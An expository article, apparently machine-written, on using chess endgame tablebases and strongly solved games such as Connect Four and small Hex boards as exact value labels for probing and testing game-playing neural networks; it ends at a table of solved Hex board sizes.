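# Endgame tablebases and solved small games as exact value labels for probing game-playing networks

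## What does it mean to know the exact value of a position?

An endgame tablebase is a database that gives the result under perfect play of every legal chess position with a given small set of pieces. Complete tablebases now cover positions with up to seven pieces. Some whole games, such as Connect Four and Hex on small boards, are small enough for a computer to determine the result of every possible position. A neural network that has learned to play chess or Hex estimates who is winning, and researchers can check that estimate, the network's moves and its internal activity against these exact results. In most other work on neural networks, the reference answers come from people or from another program that is only approximately right.

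All of these are two-player, zero-sum games of perfect information. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026), a textbook on game-playing programs, explains that zero-sum means one player's win is the other's loss, and perfect information means both players know everything relevant to the game. The players take turns, and chance plays no part. Chess, checkers, Othello, Go and Hex qualify. Poker does not, because players hide their cards, and neither does backgammon, because it uses dice.

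In such a game every position has a definite result if neither player errs. That result is the position's exact value, $V^*$, which is +1 if the player to move wins, 0 for a draw, and −1 if the player to move loses. Textbooks usually credit the idea to Ernst Zermelo, who wrote about chess in 1913. Schwalbe and Walker (1997), in *Zermelo and the Early History of Game Theory*, went back to the German original and found that most modern versions of "Zermelo's theorem" match it only in part. Zermelo mainly wanted to know how long a forced win can take. He argued that it never needs more moves than the game has positions, because in a longer win some position would repeat, and the winner could have played the first time as on the second. Dénes König objected in 1927 that this assumes the loser also repeats. László Kalmár soon repaired the argument and stated clearly that every position is a win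 for one player, a win for the other, or a draw.

### Backward induction on seven positions

The standard way to compute exact values is backward induction, which starts where the game ends. (Zermelo did not use it; Schwalbe and Walker trace its first appearance to von Neumann and Morgenstern in 1944.) A terminal position takes its score from the rules. In chess, for example, the player to move in a checkmate position has lost, so the value is −1. Every other position takes its value from the positions one move later. Takizawa (2024), in *Semi-Strongly solved*, gives the rule in its compact form, where $s \cdot m$ is the position that move $m$ leads to:

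$$V^*(s) = \begin{cases} \text{score under the rules}, & \text{if } s \text{ is terminal,} \\ \max_{m} \; -V^*(s \cdot m), & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The minus sign is needed because a move passes the turn to the opponent, so the next position's value is given from the opponent's point of view.

A made-up game with seven positions illustrates the rule. White starts at A and can move to B or C. Black then makes the last move, from B to D or E, or from C to F or G. D is a win for White, E and F are draws, and G is a loss for White. It would be White's turn at all four endings, so these scores are already from the point of view of the side to move.

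| Position | To move | Calculation | Exact value |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | White (game over) | rules | +1 |
| E | White (game over) | rules | 0 |
| F | White (game over) | rules | 0 |
| G | White (game over) | rules | −1 |
| B | Black | max(−1, 0) | 0 |
| C | Black | max(0, +1) | +1 |
| A | White | max(0, −1) | 0 |

At B, Black chooses the draw at E over White's win at D, so B is a draw. At C, Black can move to G and win, so C is a win for Black. White's only correct first move is therefore B, and the game is a draw.

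The same numbers give a test for any single move. A move is correct exactly when $-V^*(\text{next position}) = V^*(s)$, and several moves in one position may satisfy this condition. *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games* (Garrido Merchán, 2026) uses it to check game-playing networks. The exact value already assumes the best choice, so a move can only preserve it or lower it for the player who makes it. White's move from A to C is an outcome-changing mistake because it turns a draw into a loss.

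In real games, a "position" has to include everything the rules take into account, such as whose turn it is and, in some games, a count of repetitions, because identical boards can have different values when these differ. The formula also assumes that play ends, but in many games the pieces can move back and forth forever. *On Strongly Solving Chinese Checkers* (Sturtevant, 2019) handles this by finding all the wins and losses first and treating the remaining positions as draws. Loops also matter when a player uses the exact value to choose moves, because the value alone separates correct moves from mistakes but does not rank the correct ones. *Calculating Ultra-Strong and Extended Solutions for Nine Men's Morris* (2014) describes a program that looks one move ahead in a complete table of values. Such a program never gives up a win, but it can keep moving between won positions without winning.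 The usual fix is to store the number of moves to the win as well.

### Why only a strong solution labels arbitrary positions

Backward induction is simple but far too slow for most games. Plaat estimates that chess has about 10⁴⁷ positions; at a nanosecond each, going through them would take some 3 × 10³⁰ years. People who solve games therefore often find the values of only some positions, and the word "solved" has three meanings. *Searching for Solutions in Games and Artificial Intelligence* (Allis, 1994) sets out these meanings, and most later authors follow it.

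A game is ultra-weakly solved when the value of the starting position is known, even if no strategy for achieving it is. Hex is the usual example. Because it has no draws and an extra move never hurts, the first player wins on a board of any size, but this argument does not identify a winning move. A game is weakly solved when a strategy is also known, for both players, that secures at least this value from the start. It is strongly solved when such a strategy is known for every legal position. Allis adds that the strategy must run on reasonable resources, roughly a good computer and a few minutes per move. Under that definition, a strong solution can be a stored table or, as Sturtevant points out, a program that recomputes the value on request, so exact labels can come from a tablebase or a solver.

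An ultra-weak solution labels one position. The proof behind a weak solution can run through billions of positions, but most of what it establishes about them is too loose to serve as a label. This happens even in the seven-position game. To prove that A is a draw, one has to show that White gets at least a draw by moving to B, which requires checking D and E, and that C is no better for White. For C, the draw at F is enough, because Black can move there and hold White to a draw. G can therefore be left out of the proof, which leaves C marked "at most a draw for White". C is in fact lost for White, so labeling it "draw" would be wrong.

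Solvers skip positions in this way on purpose to save work. For a regular tree with $w$ moves per position and a depth of $d$ moves, Plaat gives the smallest number of end positions that can prove the root's value as $w^{\lceil d/2 \rceil} + w^{\lfloor d/2 \rfloor} - 1$. With ten moves per position and a depth of six, that is 1,999 of the million end positions.

Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues (2007) proved in *Checkers Is Solved* that checkers is a draw, but their proof has the same gaps. They established that after one of Black's opening moves, one White reply leads to exactly a draw and the other six give Black at least a draw. The proof did not require them to determine whether Black is winning after any of those six. They add that if a player makes a losing mistake, the proof tree may not contain the opponent's winning moves. Takizawa (2023), in *Othello is Solved*, similarly proved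 Othello a draw by solving about 1.5 billion positions with 36 empty squares, out of roughly 10²⁸ positions in the whole game. He does not guarantee that the resulting program will punish a blunder.

This matters for testing networks because the interesting positions are often ones that perfect players would never reach. A network in training makes mistakes, and so does its opponent. Takizawa's later paper proposes an intermediate option, the semi-strong solution, which covers every position that can arise when at least one side keeps to a fixed choice of best moves. In the seven-position game, that would be every position except F, which arises only if White errs and Black then errs too. For Connect Four, the semi-strong solution is thousands of times smaller than the strong one, so nearly all positions arise only after both players have departed from the chosen best moves, and only a strong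 solution labels them.

A strong solution can cover part of a game. Chess endgames are the main example, and checkers is another. Schaeffer and colleagues computed the value of all 39 trillion checkers positions with ten pieces or fewer, about one in 13 million of the positions in the full game.

### The network, the search and the probe

AlphaZero, a program by the company DeepMind that learned chess, Go and shogi by playing against itself, has the best-known design for a game-playing network. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) describes the chess version. The network receives the board as a stack of 8 × 8 grids of numbers, and most of the grids mark where one kind of piece stands. The stack then passes through twenty shared layers, each of which transforms the output of the one before into 16,384 numbers, called activations. After the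 last shared layer, the network splits into two outputs. The policy head gives each move a probability, and the value head gives a single number that estimates how the game will end. The network learns to make this estimate from the results of its own games.

AlphaZero chooses its moves with a Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) guided by the network, so it does not always play the move that the policy head rates highest. The search explores future moves, following those that the policy head favours or that have turned out well so far. When it reaches a new position, it evaluates that position with the value head and uses the result to update its estimates of the moves that led there. In the training games McGrath and colleagues describe, the program does this 800 times before each move, and after the opening phase it plays the move it has explored most. Like backward induction, the search passes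 information from later positions to earlier ones. But it looks at a small sample of continuations, starts from estimates instead of final results, and averages values where backward induction takes a maximum.

A probe is a second, much smaller model that a researcher trains on the activations of one layer while the network stays fixed. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced the linear version, which multiplies each activation by a weight, adds the results and turns the sum into a prediction. For exact values, the prediction is "win", "draw" or "loss". If the probe is right on positions it has not seen, the layer contains information about the label that a simple model can read.

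### Correct play, presence and use

A researcher with exact labels can ask whether a network plays correctly, whether its activations contain the exact value, and whether it uses that information to choose its moves. The answers can differ. A network that always takes the left-hand branch plays position A of the small game perfectly, although it represents nothing about who is winning. Its fault shows only when it has to move for Black, because the left-hand branch turns a draw into a loss at B and a win into a draw at C. In another network, a layer may hold the exact value in a form that a probe can easily decode, while the policy head relies on something else.

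Exact labels let a researcher determine whether a move is correct, because every move either keeps the position's exact value or does not. Without them, the researcher has to compare the network with a stronger program, and when the two disagree, either may be wrong. Garrido Merchán's experiment illustrates how much exact checks can reveal. He had a language model write the weights of ten small game-playing networks directly, with no training, and checked six of them on every reachable position, up to 104,399 in one game. Two further networks, for chess endgames, succeeded in 84.9 and 100 per cent of cases when the task was to give checkmate in one move, but in only 0.57 and 9.13 per cent in full play against an opponent. Researchers also have to specify whether such a result is for the policy head alone or for the same network with tree search, because one can err where the other does not.

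The exact value of a position follows from the position itself, so the board given to the network already contains it in full, and no layer can add information that the input lacks. As McGrath and colleagues explain, a layer can put that information into a form that a limited decoder, such as a linear probe, can use. Probing therefore tests how accessible the exact value is at a given layer, compared with the raw board. McGrath and colleagues probed for several quantities, including the score that the chess program Stockfish 8 gives a position. A probe that predicts this score well agrees with Stockfish, even where Stockfish is wrong. When the label is exact, the probe's mistakes can come from the activations or from the probe itself, but not from the label.

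Even a very accurate probe does not show whether the network uses the information that the probe decodes. *What do your logits know?* (2026) calls the distinction between available information and information with a causal role well established, and the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) treats decodability as a correlational finding. McGrath and colleagues accept the same limit for their own probes. The problem is worse with more powerful probes. Belinkov's review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) quotes an earlier warning that a complex probe may infer features that the network never uses. To test whether the network uses the information, a researcher has to change the activations and see whether the chosen move changes. Exact labels cannot replace that experiment, but they make it more precise. With them, the researcher can pick two positions that look almost the same but have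 different exact values, and know which moves are correct in each before copying activations from one to the other.

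## How does a chess endgame tablebase label every position?

Computers build endgame tablebases by retrograde analysis, a form of backward induction that works on all the positions of an endgame together. The program starts from the checkmates and works backwards one move at a time until it finds no more wins.

*Thomas Ströhlein's Endgame Tables* (Haworth, 2020) reprints the 1965 paper in which the mathematician Richard Bellman proposed computing exact values for endgames. Bellman separated reversible moves, such as a king's step, from captures and pawn moves, which are irreversible. Each irreversible move leads to a different, usually simpler endgame, so a program can solve those endgames first and then look up their results. Ströhlein's 1970 doctoral thesis is the earliest known publication on building endgame tables by computer.

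### Working backwards from checkmate

King and rook against king, KRk for short, is a convenient example because it has three pieces and Black can at best draw. Hurd, in *Formal Verification of Chess Endgame Databases*, counts 223,944 legal positions with Black to move and 175,168 with White to move. The second number is smaller because Black's king cannot be in check when it is White's turn. The computation has five steps:

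1. List every legal position, once for each side to move.
2. Mark the checkmates as lost for Black.
3. Mark a White-to-move position as won if at least one move leads to a position marked lost.
4. Mark a Black-to-move position as lost if Black has a legal move and every legal move leads to a position marked won.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until nothing changes, and call the remaining positions draws.

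Hurd writes the same procedure as two growing sets. $B_n$ contains the Black-to-move positions in which White can force checkmate within $n$ moves, and $W_n$ contains the White-to-move positions one move away from them:

$$B_0 = \{\text{checkmates}\}, \qquad W_n = \{p : \text{some White move leads from } p \text{ into } B_n\}$$

$$B_{n+1} = B_n \cup \{p : \text{Black has a legal move in } p \text{, and every one leads into } W_n\}$$

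The condition that Black has a legal move excludes stalemates. In a stalemate, the player to move has no legal move but is not in check, and the game is a draw.

Chess players name a square by its column (a to h) and its row (1 to 8, counted from White's side). If White has a king on b6 and a rook on c8, and Black's king is on a8, Black is in checkmate, so step 2 marks the position. If the rook is on c1 instead and it is White's turn, the rook can move to c8, so step 3 marks this position as won. If the rook is still on c1 but Black's king is on b8 and it is Black's turn, the king can move only to a8, because the rook covers c8 and White's king covers a7, b7 and c7. That move leads to the position step 3 marked as won for White, so step 4 marks this one as lost.

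Bain and van Hoff (1994), in *Chess Endgame Database for White King and Rook against Black King (KRK)*, give the number of Black-to-move positions at each distance from mate. Their 28,056 positions are Hurd's 223,944 with rotations and mirror images counted once. In 27 positions Black is already checkmated. In another 78 White mates on the next move whatever Black does, and in 246 White needs two moves. The counts peak at 4,553 positions for fourteen moves and fall to 390 for sixteen, the maximum. The other 2,796 positions are draws. Without the symmetry reduction there are 22,244 draws, and Garrido Merchán describes them all as stalemates or positions where Black can take an undefended rook. With White to move, all 175,168 positions are wins, so a probe for the result would have only one label there.

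The unmarked positions are draws because the defender can stay among them forever. If Black is to move in an unmarked position and is not stalemated, Black has at least one move to another position that White cannot win. From there, White has no move to a position marked lost for Black.

In most endgames either side can win, so the program also has to run the procedure with the colours swapped. In Hurd's counts for king and queen against king and rook (KQkr), when the side with the rook is to move, the side with the queen wins 66 per cent of the positions, the side with the rook wins 29 per cent, and the rest are draws.

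Captures also complicate the stopping rule. With king, queen and rook against king and White to move, Hurd's program found no new wins after six moves. But Black can sometimes capture the queen and leave king and rook against king, where mate may take sixteen moves, so the program had to continue to the sixteenth round to prove that nothing was missing.

The procedure is short, but programmers have made mistakes in it. Hurd and Haworth collect the known cases in *Data Assurance in Opaque Computations*. One generator at first failed to record the checkmates in endgames whose longest win takes a single move, and the error spread to seven four-piece and 35 five-piece tables. Jonathan Schaeffer's team compared its checkers databases with an independent computation and found errors in both. Agreement between separately written programs is therefore better evidence than a program's check of its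 own output. There is such agreement for KRk, because Garrido Merchán rebuilt the table from scratch and got the same counts as Hurd. Hurd had also derived the tables for all pawnless endgames with up to four pieces from the rules of chess, using a theorem prover, a program that checks every step of a logical proof.

The largest tables have had less scrutiny. When *Chess endgame news* (Haworth, 2019) described the new seven-piece tables, the program for verifying them still shared much of its code with the program that generated them.

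### Three ways to measure the distance to a win

Most tables store a distance as well as the result, so that a player can finish a won game. Lichess' *Op1*, an article by the free chess site about its newest tables, compares three measures:

- **Distance to mate** is the number of moves until checkmate.
- **Distance to conversion** is the number of moves until checkmate, a winning capture or a winning promotion, whichever comes first.
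- **Distance to zeroing** is the number of moves until checkmate, a winning capture or a winning pawn move of any kind.

The last name refers to the fifty-move rule. A player can claim a draw once both sides have made fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move, and any capture or pawn move resets the count to zero. In KRk the three distances are equal, because White has nothing to capture and no pawn to move.

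Gaviota and Syzygy are the free tablebases that researchers use most. Gaviota gives the result and the distance to mate for positions with up to five pieces, according to *Gaviota endgame tablebase probing* in the manual for python-chess, a Python library that reads both tablebases. Syzygy covers up to seven pieces and gives the distance to zeroing, which is the distance to the next capture or pawn move. Hurrying towards that move can look unnatural, but it preserves every win that the fifty-move rule allows, as revoof explains in *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*. Gaviota is the better choice when the length of the win matters. In *On the Road to Perfection?*, Haque, Wei and Müller (2022) used Gaviota's exact labels to test the program Leela Chess Zero, and its distance to mate, in plies, to sort positions by difficulty.

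A program that mistakes distance to zeroing for distance to mate can play badly. Hurd and Haworth give a position in which White's queen can take Black's rook for free. The distance to zeroing is one move before the capture, but afterwards it becomes the distance to checkmate, which can be ten moves with king and queen against king. The program therefore passes up the rook and keeps giving check, because the positions without a capture appear closer to mate. The same jump would affect a probe trained to predict distance to zeroing, since two positions one move apart can have very different labels even though the same side is winning in both.

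### Wins that the fifty-move rule turns into draws

In some endgames the winner needs far more than fifty moves to make a capture. The longest case with seven pieces, which revoof reports from an earlier project, takes 1,034 plies. White wins that position if play can go on indefinitely, but under the fifty-move rule Black can claim a draw long before the capture. Syzygy therefore uses five labels instead of three. python-chess' *Syzygy endgame tablebase probing* gives their numerical codes, all from the point of view of the player to move:

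| Code | Name | Without the fifty-move rule | With the rule, counter at zero | Distance to zeroing in plies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Win | win | win | 1 to 100 |
| 1 | Cursed win | win | draw | above 100 |
| 0 | Draw | draw | draw | 0 |
| −1 | Blessed loss | loss | draw | below −100 |
| −2 | Loss | loss | loss | −1 to −100 |

A researcher who wants a single exact value must choose between the third and fourth columns. Gaviota's labels follow the third. For a network that learned from games played under the fifty-move rule, cursed wins and blessed losses should count as draws. The choice makes no difference in pawnless endgames with up to four pieces, because the longest win in Hurd's tables takes 40 moves.

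The distances need more careful reading than the results. A win can be cursed because of a later phase, as when White can force a capture in ten plies but the resulting endgame takes too long to win. Syzygy adds 100 to the distance in such cases, so a recorded distance of 110 can mean either 110 plies or ten.

Some distances are also off by one. The python-chess manual has an example with White's king on c7, bishop on e6 and knight on d5, Black's king on e2, and Black to move. The table gives a result of −2 and a distance of −53. White has nothing to capture, so the count must end with White's mating move. Black moves first, so the number of plies must be even, and the true distance is 54. Syzygy never rounds where that would change the result, so its win, draw and loss labels remain exact.

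### When the network has seen a different game

Neither Gaviota nor Syzygy includes positions in which a player may still castle. This matters little in practice. Hurd and Haworth report that castling rights had never lasted to move 49 of a game, although they do occur in composed puzzles.

The missing history is a more serious problem for testing networks. Syzygy's result assumes that the position arose directly from a capture or a pawn move, so the counter is at zero and no earlier position can recur. In a real game, both the counter and earlier positions may matter. Suppose White needs sixteen moves to mate in KRk and the counter already stands at 90 plies. The table gives a win, but Black can claim a draw after five more moves by each side. As a rough rule, a Syzygy win at distance $n$ still holds with the counter at $c$ only if $n + c$ is at most 100. The game can also be drawn by repetition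 if White's only winning route passes through a position that has already occurred twice.

Haque and colleagues note that Leela, like AlphaZero, receives a sequence of recent board positions as input. The game results it learns from also include draws by repetition and under the fifty-move rule. When the input shows that such a draw is near, the network may correctly estimate a draw for a position the table labels a win, and a simple comparison would count this as an error. A position taken straight from a table has no history, so the researcher has to fill in the part of the input reserved for earlier boards, and the resulting kind of input may never have appeared in training.

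The cleanest test positions come directly after a capture or pawn move in a real game, because their history is genuine and cannot affect the result. A newer table format would help with other positions. noobpwnftw's *Add chess.chesstb* proposes adding it to python-chess. The tables give the distance to mate under the fifty-move rule for any value of the counter, so they would remove the mismatch over the counter but not the one over repetitions.

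### One board with two exact values

The same arrangement of pieces can have different results depending on whose turn it is. With White's king on e4, a White pawn on e3 and Black's king on e6, the game is a draw if White is to move, but White wins if Black is to move.

If it is Black's turn, Black's king has to step aside to d6 or f6, or back to d7, e7 or f7, because White's king covers d5, e5 and f5. White's king can then reach the fifth row, going to f5 if Black's king moved to d6, to d5 if it moved to f6, and to e5 if it retreated. White's king no longer blocks its pawn, so White can play the pawn from e3 to e4 when a king move would be inconvenient, and Black has to give way again. The same struggle follows one row higher, until White's king reaches d7 or f7 and guards the pawn's last three squares, e6, e7 and e8. The pawn then becomes a queen, and king and queen against king is a win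 in at most ten moves.

If White has to move, White's king blocks the pawn and has only four legal moves. If it goes to d4 or f4, Black's king goes to d6 or f6 and again faces it with one square between them. If it retreats to d3 or f3, Black's king advances to d5 or f5. White can then push the pawn to e4, but White's king now needs to reach the sixth row, and Black's king gets back to e6 in time to stop it. White cannot make progress without losing the pawn or giving stalemate.

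From the point of view of the player to move, the exact value is 0 with White to move and −1 with Black to move. Readers can check both values on the Lichess analysis board or with the python-chess function `probe_wdl`. In standard notation, the positions are `8/8/4k3/8/4K3/4P3/8/8 w - - 0 1` and the same line with `b` in place of `w`. If the analysis is right, the function returns 0 for the first and −2 for the second. The first dash means that nobody may castle, and the 0 after the second dash is the fifty-move counter, so both positions meet Syzygy's assumptions. The pieces stand on the same squares in both positions, so a network must use whose turn it is to get both values right.

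### Seven pieces, and part of eight

The seven-piece Syzygy tables have been free since 2018, when Bojun Guo generated them with Ronald de Man's software on machines with at least a terabyte of memory. Haworth gives a total of 423,836,835,667,331 different positions with up to seven pieces. The files take up 18.4 TB, or about 0.35 bits per position by revoof's calculation. The tables for up to six pieces fit in 150 GiB. Results and distances are in separate files, so a researcher who only needs labels can leave out the distance files.

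Eight-piece tablebases are much harder to build. Lichess puts the number of legal eight-piece positions at about 3.8 × 10¹⁶, almost a hundred times the seven-piece figure. Storing their labels at Syzygy's rate of compression would take about 1,700 TB. Pawns add to the work because each can promote to any of four pieces, and the program must solve the resulting endgames first. To label king, rook and three pawns against king, rook and pawn correctly, it needs 175 eight-piece endgames. Considering only promotions to a queen would reduce that number to eight but make some labels wrong.

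In 2025 Marc Bourzutschky, who had been computing eight-piece endgames for several years, and Niklas Fiekas of Lichess began putting a large part of them online. Lichess announced the result, called op1, in February 2026. It covers positions in which at least one White pawn and one Black pawn face each other on the same column, so that neither can promote without a capture. A capture leads to a seven-piece position, which the existing tables cover. Any other move leaves the pair in place, so computing the set never requires an eight-piece position outside it. The restriction also greatly reduces the number of positions to compute, since only 120 of the 2,256 ways to place two pawns form such a pair. Op1 leaves out endgames in which one side has only a king and a pawn.

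The op1 tables take up 63 TiB and hold about 5 × 10¹⁴ positions, or 1.3 per cent of all eight-piece positions. Yet they cover about half of the eight-piece endgames that players reach, because a game starts with eight pairs of facing pawns and one pair often survives. They can therefore label many eight-piece positions from real games, but few from a random sample.

Op1's conventions also differ from Syzygy's. It stores the distance to conversion, which ignores the fifty-move rule, so a researcher combining the two sets of labels would have to count Syzygy's cursed wins as wins and its blessed losses as losses. The Op1 files also use one marker for both draws and losses, so telling them apart requires a second look-up with the colours reversed.

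Lichess does not expect a complete eight-piece set soon. In Ajedrecista's *Tablebase suggestion* (2026), a forum thread from the same month, de Man described a new generator that keeps most of its data on disk and could build eight-piece tables on a computer with 128 GB of memory. Each table would take a very long time to build, and de Man considered the finished tables far too big to handle. Bourzutschky and Fiekas have extended the idea behind op1 to some nine-piece positions with two facing pairs, where every capture leads to a position that op1 already covers.

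## How were Connect Four and small Hex boards solved, and what do their solvers return?

Chess tablebases cover only endgames, but Connect Four and small Hex boards have exact values from the first move. In both games, every move adds a piece and no piece leaves the board, so a position cannot recur and its value does not depend on how the players reached it.

### The 1988 solutions and the eight-ply dataset

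Connect Four players take turns dropping discs into an upright board with seven columns and six rows. Each disc falls to the lowest free cell in its column. The first player to line up four discs horizontally, vertically or diagonally wins, and if the board fills up first, the game is a draw.

James D. Allen announced on 1 October 1988 that the first player can force a win in Connect Four, and Victor Allis announced an independent solution 15 days later. *A Knowledge-based Approach of Connect-Four* (Allis, 1988) describes his program VICTOR, which uses nine strategic rules. Allis proved each rule correct, so VICTOR could settle many positions without playing them out. Using these rules and a search, VICTOR showed that the first player wins, and that the second player can at least draw if the first disc goes anywhere but the middle column. The exact result is a draw if the first disc goes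 in either column next to the middle, and a loss for the first player if it goes in any of the outer four.

These were weak solutions. John Tromp then computed the value of every position after eight plies, which took about 40,000 hours on the workstations of the time, according to his *John's Connect Four Playground*. A search from a later position finishes in seconds, and a search from an earlier one can stop when it reaches the eight-ply database. Connect Four was therefore strongly solved in Allis's sense, although most of its position values were not stored.

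Part of this database became a standard machine-learning dataset, *Connect-4* (Tromp, 1995), which contains the 67,557 eight-ply positions in which nobody has won yet and the next move is not forced. Each label is the exact value for the first player, who is also the player to move after eight plies, so the label equals $V^*$. There are 44,473 wins (65.8 per cent), 16,635 losses (24.6 per cent) and 6,449 draws (9.5 per cent). A classifier that always predicts "win" is therefore right 65.8 per cent of the time, and a probe has to beat that figure for its accuracy to be informative. The dataset also cannot be used to test a network on later positions or on positions where the second player is to move.

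### What the score from a Connect Four solver means

Researchers who need other positions usually use Pascal Pons's solver. It runs alpha-beta search, a form of backward induction that skips positions that can no longer affect the result, as the proof in the seven-position game skipped G. Only the position at the start of the search is sure to get its exact value, so researchers should run the solver separately on each position they want to label.

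Pons, in *Rules of the Game*, explains that the sign of the solver's score gives the winner and its size depends on when the game ends. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) gives the formula. On the standard board, a disc that wins at once when $m$ discs are already in place scores

$$\sigma = \left\lfloor \frac{7 \cdot 6 + 1 - m}{2} \right\rfloor,$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. The search passes this score back to earlier positions and changes its sign at each ply. The result is 22 minus the number of discs the winner will have played. A win with the fourth disc scores 18, and a win with the twenty-first scores 1. The empty board scores 1, because against the best defence the first player wins only on ply 41 of a possible 42.

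The score depends on both the distance to the end of the game and the number of discs already on the board, although it is easy to mistake for the distance alone. If the player to move can win in three plies, the score is 15 with 10 discs on the board but 5 with 30. A probe trained to predict the raw score could therefore do fairly well by counting discs. For a winning player who is to move and has $d$ discs on the board, the distance in plies is $2(22 - \sigma - d) - 1$. The exact value depends only on the sign of the score.

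### How Böck stored 4.5 trillion positions

Connect Four has 4,531,985,219,092 positions. In *Strongly Solving 7 × 6 ConnectFour on Consumer Grade Hardware*, Böck (2025) computed a table that gives the result of every position. The table takes up 89.6 GB, and computing it took 47 hours on one processor core with 128 GB of memory. Earlier researchers had estimated that their own method would need 93 days and 192 GB.

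Böck's program works with sets of positions rather than single positions. It stores each set as a binary decision diagram, a flow chart of yes-or-no questions about a position. To check whether a position is in the set, one starts at the top, follows the branch for each answer, and ends at 1 (in the set) or 0 (not in it). The diagram can be smaller than a list of the positions because points that lead to the same outcomes can share one continuation, and questions whose answers make no difference can be removed.

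The chart can be much smaller than the set it represents. For example, about 550 billion strings of 40 yes-or-no answers contain an odd number of yeses. A chart of all of them needs only 79 points, one for the first question and two for each of the others, because at each question it matters only whether the number of yeses so far is odd or even.

Connect Four positions are less regular, and the size of the diagram depends heavily on the choice of questions. Böck uses 50, one for whose turn it is and seven for each column. In every column, the highest "yes" marks the lowest free cell. Below it, "yes" means a disc of the first player and "no" a disc of the second. A column with one disc of the first player and one of the second on top of it is encoded, from the bottom, as yes, no, yes, no, no, no, no. The seventh question is needed for full columns, where the marker sits above the board. With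 these questions, a diagram of all 4.5 trillion positions has about 60 million points, or one for every 76,000 positions. An older scheme with 85 questions needs 95 million points, and Böck's program ran out of memory before solving the game with it.

The program first works forwards from the empty board and computes the set of all positions after each ply. It then uses backward induction from the full board to divide the positions at each ply into won, drawn and lost sets. A single backward pass is enough because each move leads to the next ply, whereas the chess procedure has to repeat its steps until nothing changes. The program needs to store only the won and lost sets, since all other positions are draws. The table takes up about 0.16 bits per position, less than half as much as seven-piece Syzygy.

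Böck's counts also show that the labels are uneven and depend on whose turn it is. The first player, who moves next after 20 plies, wins 73 per cent of the unfinished positions at that point, and the second player, who moves next after 21 plies, wins 67 per cent. About 2 per cent are draws in either case. A probe for "the first player wins" could therefore reach about 70 per cent accuracy on such positions from whose turn it is alone. Finished games also need attention, because they make up about a sixth of all positions after 20 plies and can be recognised without looking ahead.

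The table contains no distances, so Böck added an alpha-beta search that uses the table to avoid losing moves. The search confirms the 41-ply win from the centre in 9.2 seconds, compared with 128 seconds without the table. The results agree with Tromp's counts of positions on smaller boards and with an earlier partial solution of the standard board.

### Why the first player wins at Hex

Hex players take turns placing stones on a diamond-shaped board of hexagonal cells. Each player owns two opposite sides and wins by joining them with an unbroken chain of stones. Piet Hein invented the game in 1942, and John Nash invented it independently a few years later.

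Hex cannot end in a draw. *A Brief Review of Fixed Points, Hex Game and Hex Theorem* (2025) sketches an intuitive proof, which starts by filling the board with stones. At each corner, a Black side meets a White side. A path enters the board at one corner and follows the edges between cells, always with Black on the left and White on the right. Three cells meet at every junction, and the cell straight ahead is either black or white, so there is exactly one way to continue. The path cannot return to an earlier junction, because only two of the three edges there separate black from white and the path has already used both. It must leave the board at another corner, and by then either the black stones or the white stones along the path connect that player's two sides.

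The proof that the first player wins is called strategy stealing. It has four steps:

1. An extra stone of one's own never hurts. If the winning plan later calls for that cell, the player already has it and can place a stone anywhere else.
2. Suppose the second player had a winning strategy.
3. The first player could then place a stone anywhere, ignore it, and follow that strategy as if playing second. By step 1, the first player would win.
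4. Both players cannot win, so the second player has no winning strategy. Since there are no draws, the first player must have one.

The argument does not construct the winning strategy. Henderson and Hayward observe that one can learn nothing from it about what the strategy is like, and Fabiano and Hayward (2020) note in *New Hex Patterns for Fill and Prune* that nobody knows where to find even a winning first move for boards in general.

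Because moving first is such an advantage, many players use a swap rule, which lets the second player take over the first player's colour after seeing the opening move. Solvers normally assume no swap. If a network learned the game with the swap rule, the solver's value for a position after one move is not the right label, since the second player can always choose the winning side.

### Bridges and larger virtual connections

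Hex solvers avoid most of their work by recognising a win long before the winning chain is complete. They do this by looking for virtual connections, which are patterns that let a player join two stones, or a stone and a side, even if the opponent moves first. In the simplest example, the bridge, two black stones do not touch but are both next to the same two empty cells. If White takes one cell, Black takes the other and connects the stones.

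Larger connections can be built up from smaller ones. Hayward, Björnsson and colleagues (2004), in *Solving 7×7 Hex*, also define a weak connection, which the player can complete only by moving first. The set of empty cells that a connection needs is its carrier. Their program uses three rules from earlier work by Vadim Anshelevich:

- Two neighbouring cells have a virtual connection with an empty carrier.
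- Two virtual connections that meet in a cell and do not overlap form a larger virtual connection if the player has a stone in that cell. If the cell is empty, they form a weak connection.
- Several weak connections between the same two ends form a virtual connection if no empty cell belongs to all of them, because the opponent cannot block them all with one stone.

The bridge follows from these rules. Both black stones are next to each of the two empty cells, x and y, so the stones have one weak connection through x and another through y. The two carriers share no cell, so together these weak connections form a virtual connection.

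When a virtual connection joins a player's two sides, the solver can declare that player the winner and stop. If White is to move and Black has several weak connections between the Black sides, White must play in a cell that belongs to all of them, or Black will complete one that White left intact. The solver can therefore ignore every other White move.

Hayward and colleagues show this on a 7 × 7 board after White opens at b6. White's threats leave Black only 13 of the 48 empty cells to consider. The solver first tries c4 and finds that White still wins. White's winning connection after c4 does not use b5, so b5 also loses, and 11 cells remain. The three rules do not find every virtual connection, so the solver has to search.

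Solvers also skip dead cells, which no minimal winning chain can pass through, whatever the players do. Adding a stone of either colour to a dead cell leaves the position's exact value unchanged, so a researcher could add one and check whether the network's estimate wrongly changes. *Solving 8×8 Hex* (Henderson, Arneson and Hayward, 2009) reports the combined effect of several such improvements. Together, they cut the time to solve every 7 × 7 opening from more than 15 hours to just over ten minutes. The program used virtual connections in both runs.

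### Which Hex boards have been solved

Solving an opening means finding the winner after a given first move. For each board size, the table lists a computer solution and the number of positions in which the board is at most half full. Both come from *solving 10x10 hex*, a talk by Pawlewicz and Hayward (2013), which also lists an earlier computer solution of 6 × 6 openings by Enderton in 1995.

| Board | Positions at most half full | Openings solved | Computer solution |
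|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 6 | 4.0 × 10¹⁴ | all 36 | van Rijswijck, 2000 |
| 7 × 7 | 1.5 × 10²⁰ | all 49 | Hayward and colleagues, 2003 |
| 8 × 8 | 1.0 × 10²⁷ | all 64 | Henderson and colleagues, 2009 |
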